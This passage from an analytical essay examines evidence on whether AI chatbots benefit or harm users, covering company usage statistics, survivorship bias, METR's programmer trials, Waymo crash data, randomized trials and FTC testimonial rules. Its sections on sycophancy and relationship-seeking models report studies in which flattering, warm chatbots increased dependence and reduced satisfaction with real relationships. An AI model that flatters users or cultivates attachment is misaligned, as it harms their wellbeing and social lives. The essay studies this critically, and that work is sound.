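The rate is only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem and offers no way to answer "no issues", Claude will find a problem in every conversation. Claude also tends to describe small faults in strong terms, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs can group the same conversations differently. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed answers instead.

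A model's labels are easier to trust when they can be checked against a separate record. Anthropic checked a model's labels for coding sessions against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. Labels for delusion can't be checked this way, because no automatic record shows whether a user is delusional.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

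The best-known rates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of several kinds of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how often users' conversations met those definitions. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
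|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society gives the same numbers of people for the first two rows. Some users appear in more than one row. The share of users includes only those who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. OpenAI does not appear to have published new rates in 2026. If the share of users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent stayed the same while ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, their number would have risen from 1.2 million to 1.8 million.

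Even if nine in ten of the 560,000 users were misidentified, 56,000 people a week would be showing signs of psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT, far more than the handful of such complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

False alarms are a serious problem at rates this low, as OpenAI acknowledges. Let $p$ be the true share of users in crisis, $s$ the share of them that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

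$$\text{flagged} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the classifier flags 0.07% of users and catches 80% of real cases. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of users who are not in crisis, the true share in crisis is about 0.075%, or 600,000 people. If it wrongly flags 0.05%, the true share is about 0.025%, or 200,000. In both cases the classifier is right about at least 99.95% of users who are not in crisis, but the first estimate is three times the second. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't give the classifier's error rates or explain whether the published figures correct for them, though it warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve.

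A weekly rate is also hard to turn into a yearly one. The total for a year would be 1.2 million people if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but about 62 million if they were different people each week.

Even a perfect classifier would measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of the 1.2 million might have been just as suicidal without it, and some might have been worse off. The rate can also move in the wrong direction. If ChatGPT became better at helping suicidal people and another 200,000 users began to confide in it, the rate would rise from 0.15% to 0.175%. If a suicidal user died, the rate would fall slightly because that person would no longer be counted the next week.

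ChatGPT's replies to these users are closer to a measure of harm. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut by 65% the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. This is a relative figure, so if 10% of replies had fallen short, 3.5% still would, and if 1% had, 0.35% would. OpenAI published absolute rates only for its deliberately difficult test conversations, in which the new model met its standards 91% of the time and the previous one 77%. It also isn't always clear what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

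### Heavy use as evidence of benefit

Three months later, OpenAI used similar records to support a claim of benefit. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes ChatGPT as supporting patients and providers "for better health outcomes". More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care, and one in four weekly users, or about 200 million people, asks about it each week. The report also draws on success stories and a survey of 1,042 adults who had recently used AI for health care.

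These counts show that many people want help with their health and think ChatGPT is worth asking. That is some evidence of benefit, since people tend to abandon a tool that obviously fails them. But people can keep returning to a source whose errors they don't notice, and bad answers can increase the number of messages. Ten million people would send 20 million messages if each got a clear answer after two, but 40 million if confusing answers made each of them send four.

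OpenAI emphasises that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If clinics open only on weekdays, they are closed for 73% of the week, so messages sent at a steady rate day and night would produce roughly the same result. But clinics are closed for only 60% of the hours between 7am and 11pm, when most people are awake, so people may turn to ChatGPT somewhat more when they can't see a doctor. OpenAI could check this by comparing the timing of health conversations with that of all other conversations.

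The report also counts more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Its state-by-state figures for a sample month total only about 555,000, so one of the two is probably mislabelled. Either figure shows that people in these places ask ChatGPT about health, but not whether they get treatment sooner or skip a hospital trip they should have made.

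Like Anthropic's interviews with active users, a survey of recent users misses people who gave up, such as someone who followed bad advice a year ago and never asked again. It also has no comparison group of people who don't use AI for their health. (The report's claim that three in five American adults had used AI for health in the past three months must come from a wider group, since everyone in a sample of recent users has done so.)

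One of the success stories suggests a better use of the records. Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, described her mother's sudden loss of vision to ChatGPT, which warned of a hypertensive crisis and possible stroke. Her mother, in Indonesia, measured her blood pressure, found it dangerously high and went to hospital. The measurement is good evidence that the warning was right. OpenAI could find every conversation in which someone reported sudden loss of vision and count how often ChatGPT urged immediate care. That would show whether Santoso's experience was typical, because the count would include people who got no warning and so had no success to report.

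### Whether experience with Claude improves results

In March, Anthropic (2026) published an edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It used conversations from a week in February to compare users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the success rate was about 5 percentage points higher for the longer-standing users.

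Some of the gap arose because the two groups brought different tasks. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrowly defined task, such as financial analysis of particular companies, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

Anthropic thinks people may be learning to use Claude better. The same gap could appear if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, for an average of 60%. After six months, 90% of the first group and 30% of the second are still using Claude. If everyone has equally many conversations, the average among those who remain is

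$$\frac{0.9 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 50\%}{0.9 + 0.3} = 65\%$$

Long-standing users would be 5 points ahead because people Claude had failed were more likely to leave. Comparing users within the same task doesn't remove this effect, since someone who struggles with financial analysis can stop using Claude while someone who finds it easy continues.

The report acknowledges survivorship bias by name and states that Anthropic doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude. It also notes that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start. But its opening summary mentions only early adopters and learning by doing, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that people who stopped using Claude are missing from the data.

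Following the same accounts over time could show whether people learned or the less successful ones left. In the example, the people who stayed would have succeeded 65% of the time in both their first and sixth months, while those who left would have started at 52.5%. If people were learning, those who stayed would have succeeded less often in their first month than later. Claude improves over six months, so Anthropic would also need to subtract any improvement among new users over the same period. Better still, it could randomly offer some new users training and see whether they succeed more often.

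Relying on Claude to judge success adds another uncertainty. Experienced users may write clearer requests, which make it easier for Claude to tell when it has done what they asked. If Claude gives a wrong answer that neither it nor the user notices, the conversation will probably count as a success.

### Outside access and estimates of time saved

A company that analyses its own records also chooses which questions to ask. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, designed their own studies of Claude users. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes this is the first time outsiders have run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

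The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people misuse Claude. It altered or withheld groups covering less than 5% of the conversations in each study, mostly because they described how users had bypassed its safeguards.

The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. A mistake could have mattered in those conversations, but the figure doesn't measure how often one did. In the Oxford group's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. This is another reason to distrust satisfaction as a measure of benefit.

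METR is estimating how much time programmers save with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR (2026) had described a similar calculation in February:

$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{estimated time with AI}}$$

In the pilot, Claude guesses how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares that guess with the actual time. Early results suggest that newer models save significantly more time than older ones. METR also checked Claude's guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of programmers, and the two were correlated.

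If Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, its guesses would correlate perfectly with the true times, but every factor would be double its true value. The comparison between models would still be correct, because the error would cancel when METR divided one factor by the other. I would therefore put more weight on the finding that newer models save more time than on any particular number of hours saved, though people may also give newer models different tasks.

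The records also omit work that people do without AI. Suppose a programmer has 100 hours of work, does half of it four times as fast with Claude and does the rest by hand. The conversations show a fourfold speed-up, but the whole job takes 62.5 hours, so she is only 1.6 times as fast overall. Some recorded tasks might also never have been done without AI. If Claude spends 15 minutes on a chart that would have taken three hours by hand, the speed-up is twelvefold, but a programmer who wouldn't otherwise have made the chart has saved no time. METR's experiments, by contrast, probably understate the speed-up. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who don't want to work without AI increasingly decline to take part.

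The pilot gave outside researchers less access than Anthropic's staff have. It excluded business customers, and the Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The researchers couldn't read conversations to check Claude's labels. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading groups on Claude data. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

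Each study also drew a separate random sample from a short period, so none could follow the same people over time. According to Anthropic's privacy analysis, this protects users, and the company would need to revisit the analysis if it supported longer studies. The same design prevents outsiders from finding out whether the people who left Claude had done worse.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

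Driverless cars show how much more a company can learn when it knows the outcome and has a comparison group. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, November 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, they had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been expected to have 1,023.

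Waymo's figures come from the crash reports that federal rules require. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same counties, and Waymo weights them toward the areas where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes.

Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, based on a national estimate, and raises the human rate to compensate. Chatbot companies have no such estimate of reporting rates. The unreported share may differ in Waymo's cities, but even without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

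Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) got a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes their study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. They removed duplicates from the federal reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

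The study relied on mileage that Waymo published voluntarily. Other driverless car companies must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. If companies publish their mileage only when the results are good, the public record will make driverless cars in general look safer than they are.

There are several other reasons to be careful with the 82%:

- *Empty cars.* The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the gap, because Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.
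- *Miles without passengers.* If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is still 64% below the human rate, and human taxis drive empty miles too.
- *Which humans.* The comparison includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If impaired drivers accounted for 2% of miles and 30% of injury crashes, the rate for everyone else would be about 2.7, and Waymo's would be 75% lower.
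- *Time of day.* Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo couldn't adjust for this because the data on human mileage are annual averages. If its cars drive more at night than people do, the 82% understates their advantage.

*Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the institute's findings, reports that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. This counts against another possible concern, that Waymo's cars avoid hitting things by braking so cautiously that other drivers run into them.

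The biggest gap in the evidence is freeways, which both analyses leave out even though they account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Sataua reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It says there were no injuries or collisions. An 82% reduction in injuries on city streets was little help in deciding whether to allow freeway rides, and crash counts would not have revealed the problem before a crash happened.

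## Controlled experiments on whether AI helps or harms

Waymo's comparison needed corrections because its cars and human drivers don't make the same trips. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding at random who uses a product.

Let $Y_1$ be how a person would fare with the product and $Y_0$ how the same person would fare without it, and let $E$ stand for an average. When people choose for themselves, the gap between users and non-users has two parts:

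$$E[Y_1 \mid \text{users}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{non-users}] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{users}]}_{\text{effect on users}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid \text{users}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{non-users}]}_{\text{gap without the product}}$$

Suppose a chatbot's users average 12 on a loneliness scale and non-users average 10, but the users would have averaged 13 without the chatbot. The chatbot made its users one point less lonely, even though they are still two points lonelier than non-users. Without it, the difference would have been three points. If a coin flip decides who gets the chatbot, the assignment can't depend on how lonely someone is. In a large trial, that three-point difference would shrink to nearly zero, and the gap between the groups would be close to the chatbot's effect.

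Random assignment doesn't solve every problem. People who refuse to enrol are missing from both groups, and selection bias returns if more people drop out of one group than the other. Participants nearly always know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations can affect how they feel. The result also depends on what the group without the chatbot did instead.

### METR's experiments with programmers

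In early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their ordinary work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI for that task. The programmers defined the tasks before the flip, so AI could not look better merely because it led them to write longer code or split one job into several.

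When they could use AI, the programmers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Across 246 tasks, access to AI made the work take 19% longer. The programmers had forecast that AI would shorten the work by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed AI had shortened it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

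These programmers were experts describing work they had just finished, and METR paid them by the hour regardless of what they said. If they had written to Anthropic about the time they thought AI had saved them, their testimonials would have been sincere but, on average, wrong. A programmer who has just finished a task with AI can't go back and do it for the first time without AI, so they can't feel how long it would have taken.

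The result is now out of date as a measurement of what AI does for programmers. It covers a few people who knew their projects unusually well and used models from early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same work.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the estimates in February:

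| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group, second experiment | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, second experiment | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some programmers and tasks were missing from the data. More programmers refused to join, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of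 those tasks.

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, 70 of them take nine and a half hours and the other 30 take two. AI cuts the total from 1,000 hours to 725, a saving of 27.5%. If the programmer leaves the 30 tasks that AI speeds up most out of an experiment, even a perfectly run test of the other 70 will show a saving of only 5%.

The selection bias here is the opposite of that in testimonials, because the most satisfied users stayed away. METR had made this worse by cutting the pay to $50 an hour. Programmers also withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time, but in the first experiment such expectations were wrong by 43 percentage points. Leaving out these tasks probably hid some benefit, though nobody can say how much.

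Measuring time had also become harder. A programmer can now leave an AI agent working on one task while starting another. If two tasks run side by side for an hour and the programmer records an hour for each, the log shows two hours of work when only one has passed.

METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from withholding tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who refuse to work without AI. METR's analysis of Claude Code records doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it relies on Claude's guess about how long the work would have taken without it.

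### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or a free choice of topic). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

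The assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

News reports concentrated on the heavy users, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so the trial is no better than a survey at showing whether heavy use causes loneliness. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, which removes part of the problem but doesn't account for changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking to ChatGPT every night, and the data would look as though the chatbot had caused the loneliness. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* states that these correlations are not causal.

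Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues make the same criticism in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, and add that the effects were small and that participants used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day on average. They would rather emphasise the finding, from the early version of the trial paper, that participants were on average less lonely after the four weeks than before. This has a similar weakness, because everybody in the trial had a chatbot and so it can't show whether they would have become less lonely without one. People may be more likely to sign up for such a study when they are feeling low, and many of them would have recovered anyway.

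The lack of differences between conditions has the same limit, because all nine versions could have helped people equally or harmed them equally. Ophir and colleagues recommend assigning the amount of use at random, which would directly test the claim about heavy users. They also caution against treating a lack of clear evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

### Liking a chatbot and benefiting from it

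A developer that relies on ratings needs to know whether people who enjoy a chatbot also benefit from it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured both enjoyment and benefit in 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

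The chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers altered its internal calculations to increase or decrease how much it sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or talking about itself. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five levels of this behavior.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. People also reported a slightly better mood after conversations with the warmer versions, by about 2.5 points, but this advantage faded too. Yet over the month the same people reported more sadness when conversations ended and a greater wish for AI companionship in future.

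None of this detectably improved their lives. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between the warmer and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small effects. A company that compared first-day ratings would have launched a warm version, even though wellbeing after a month gave no reason to prefer it.

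Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but wanted it more, a pattern seen in addiction, and found it in about 23% of participants. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer versions led to roughly one more such person for every 23 users. These people would be among the least likely to stop using a product, so a company that judged its product by user retention would count them as successes.

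*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they had followed its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve as a result.

By contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students with access to Flourish, a mental health app, scored higher than others on positive emotions such as calm. The analysis included every student assigned to the app, even those who hardly opened it. This approach, called *intention-to-treat* analysis, avoids the survivorship bias that would have come from dropping the students who gave up. Flourish was designed to support mental health, so its results don't carry over to a general chatbot that someone confides in.

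### Taking AI away

Trials that give people a chatbot provide little evidence about those who have used one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants. The block lasted 14 days for one group and one day for the control group, which was blocked at all only so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study.

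Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for 14 days. This is a small effect. If both groups started out alike, a random person from the 14-day group would end up less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time. Participants in the 14-day group also saw more people face to face, and 8% of them mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their emotional state, broader wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly.

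No one would complain to OpenAI about this kind of harm, if it is one, because a person who asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap has no reason to notice that they missed a conversation with a neighbour.

Meta's objection to its own halted experiment also applies here, because participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was larger, at 0.16 standard deviations, but only 66% of the control group answered that survey, compared with 76% of the 14-day group. If those who didn't answer were disproportionately the lonelier members of the 14-day group, or the less lonely members of the control group, nonresponse would account for part of the gap.

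Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. As in METR's second experiment, this left out the people who value AI most, such as someone who would have wanted $500 because her job depends on it. The result is a fair estimate for people who can do without AI fairly easily, but it could be badly wrong for those who can't.

### Patients with chatbots and clinicians with chatbots

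Medical trials show that results can depend heavily on who is using the model. In a trial at the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

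The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Users often left out important details, and the models' answers mixed good suggestions with bad ones. A company that tested its model without users would have expected a large benefit.

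A study in Kenyan clinics, which OpenAI cited when it promoted GPT-5, found instead that clinicians made fewer errors with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi that uses the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups.

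Every clinician who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved the quality of their care. The measurements matched the users' opinions, unlike in METR's first experiment, but someone who had only those opinions could not have told the two cases apart.

Penda had spent years on such tools, trying rule-based reminders and then an earlier AI assistant, before it redesigned the tool to alert clinicians at important moments without wearing them out. It also worked closely with staff to get them to use the tool. The 16% is therefore the combined effect of the model and all that work, and another clinic that only bought access to GPT-4o might see a much smaller effect.

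The two results are compatible because a clinician knows which details matter and can reject a bad suggestion, while a worried person at home may not be able to do either. The Oxford trial may understate how well chatbots serve patients, because its participants read about invented cases. People with real symptoms know more about them and have more reason to keep asking questions. Newer models may also be better at asking for details that users leave out.

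### Harmful compared with what?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), later published in *Science*, reports the most prominent experiments on flattery. Participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were afterward more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the model more, thought its answers were better, and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may explain these results.

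The *Science* paper concludes that sycophancy is harmful. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, replies that this depends on what people would have done otherwise. The experiments compare one AI with another, and in one of them the researchers told the non-sycophantic model to regard the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from that model's disapproval rather than the other's sycophancy. The paper also reports that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. People are more likely to ask someone close to them, such as a spouse, who may well take their side.

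Suppose people's willingness to apologise, on a ten-point scale, averages 7 after they talk to a critical AI, 5 after a sycophantic AI and 4 after a sympathetic friend. The sycophantic AI then lowers willingness by two points compared with the critical AI, and raises it by one compared with the friend. Both comparisons are correct. (Whether a lower score is a harm at all depends on who was in the wrong.)

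The right comparison depends on the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have to choose between versions of a model, so the comparison in *Science* is close to the one they need. If a franker version would leave users better off, the fact that their friends also flatter them doesn't justify the flattering version. But anyone who claims that chatbots have made people worse at resolving conflicts needs Tappin's comparison between chatbots and whatever they replaced.

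*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of scolding by including a neutral model, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The main trial followed 1,364 American participants for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic model felt better understood by it and found it more helpful than those with the neutral model did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), even though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that friends and relatives seemed less understanding in comparison with the sycophantic model.

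In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without being told which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore favour the version that left people less satisfied with their friends.

Researchers studying loneliness have tried a wider range of comparisons than those studying any other outcome. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a trial of 296 first-year students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, they exchanged daily messages with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*,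 loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes with GPT-3, an anonymous stranger, YouTube or their own thoughts.

| What the chatbot or AI use was compared with | Trial | Loneliness with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Watching YouTube or sitting alone for 15 minutes | Described by Tappin | Lower |
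| Talking to an online stranger for 15 minutes | Described by Tappin | About the same |
| Writing one sentence a day for two weeks | Li | About the same |
| Texting a fellow student for two weeks | Li | Higher |
| Two weeks without AI assistants | Zhao and colleagues | Higher |

A company could advertise the first row and a critic could quote the last two, and both would be truthful. The rows differ in timing as well as in what they compare. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better immediately after talking to a chatbot, but that making someone happy for a moment isn't hard. A grateful message written that evening would reflect this short-term effect.

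The same question applies to the best-known trial of an AI therapist. Therabot, a chatbot that experts had trained for mental health treatment, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks, compared with a control group on a waiting list for it. Tappin points out that waiting for treatment may make people feel worse, which would exaggerate the benefit. But a waiting list is the right comparison for someone who faces months of waiting for a human therapist.

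To choose the right comparison, researchers need to know what chatbots replaced, and that can change. Tappin observes that once most people use chatbots, the friend you would have called may be unavailable because they are talking to one.

### Harms too rare or too slow for these trials

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 120,000 people. But a trial that gave the chatbot to 1,000 people would have a 90% chance of including none of them:

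$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.90$$

If the same harm also happens without chatbots, researchers have to detect an increase. They would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The trial that exposed rofecoxib's risks could be far smaller because heart attacks and strokes were much more common among the patients in it. None of the trials described here could show whether chatbots cause or prevent suicides.

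Researchers must also protect their participants, which can remove the harm they are looking for. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day Google DeepMind trial of chatbots that tailor relationship advice to the user. It reports that in a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this before the main trial. They were right to do so, but the main trial therefore tested a safer chatbot than the pilot had. They also excluded anyone who missed a daily session, so the 992 people in the results would not include a participant who found the second conversation upsetting and quit.

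Few of these trials lasted longer than a month. Some studies follow people for a year, but they observe how people choose to use chatbots instead of assigning that use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. Those who had used it more as a companion tended to have lower wellbeing, which the study links to spending less time with people. The researchers kept 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, and used the Heckman method to correct for the 63% who didn't return. Carhart and colleagues had trouble with that method when they studied mutual funds. 404 Media describes another study, of more than 2,000 people over 12 months, in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. Each could have caused the other, or something else in people's lives could have caused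 both.

A year is also longer than many models stay in use. Luettgau, Bean and the Kenyan researchers all tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Findings about speed and accuracy go out of date fastest. A finding that people see less of their friends when they can ask a machine for help may hold for longer, since a better model would give them even less reason to ask a friend.

Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour towards users, on the same scale as their five versions of Llama. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28, where 0 was Llama's normal behaviour and 1 was the warmest version. Attachment peaked at about 0.5, and models were moving closer to that score each year. Anyone can score a new model the same way and see where it falls on the curve, so the results can remain useful for later models. However, a more capable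 model might affect people differently at the same score.

Developers helped to run several of these trials. Four of the researchers on the OpenAI and MIT trial worked for OpenAI, which also took part in the Kenyan study, and the five-day trial's authors were all at Google DeepMind. Developers can supply money, access to models and large numbers of users. They also sometimes publish unfavourable results, as OpenAI did when it co-published the finding that heavy users fared worse. The researchers at MIT and Google DeepMind registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering outcome after seeing the results. But registration doesn't oblige a company to run a trial whose result it fears, or to finish one that starts badly, as Meta's did.

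## What evidence a claim of benefit should need

An AI company can decline to run a trial whose result it fears, but American advertising law limits what it can claim without one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with customer testimonials for decades, and it treats a testimonial in an advertisement as a much broader claim than the customer made.

### Testimonials in advertising

Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), an advertisement that quotes a happy customer implies that the product works. If the quote concerns a key feature, it usually also implies that other customers can expect a similar result. The advertiser needs evidence for both claims, and testimonials don't count as scientific evidence for either. A company that repeats one user's story must therefore be able to show that the user benefited, that the product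 caused the benefit, and that other users can expect a similar one.

Disclaimers rarely get around this. In one of the FTC's examples, three homeowners say that a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150, but fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more. Adding "Results not typical" would not fix the ad. When the FTC tested that wording and a stronger one on other ads, people still tended to think the results were representative. The seller should instead disclose what buyers usually save, such as $35 a month.

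Another example describes survivorship bias without using the term. A customer in an ad for a diet programme says he lost 50 pounds in six months, and the ad truthfully adds that people who stick with the programme for six months typically lose 35. But only a fifth of those who start it last that long, so the FTC considers the disclosure inadequate. If those who quit lost 5 pounds on average, the average for everyone who started would be

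$$0.2 \times 35 + 0.8 \times 5 = 11 \text{ pounds}$$

An AI company that advertised the results of its long-standing users would have the same problem.

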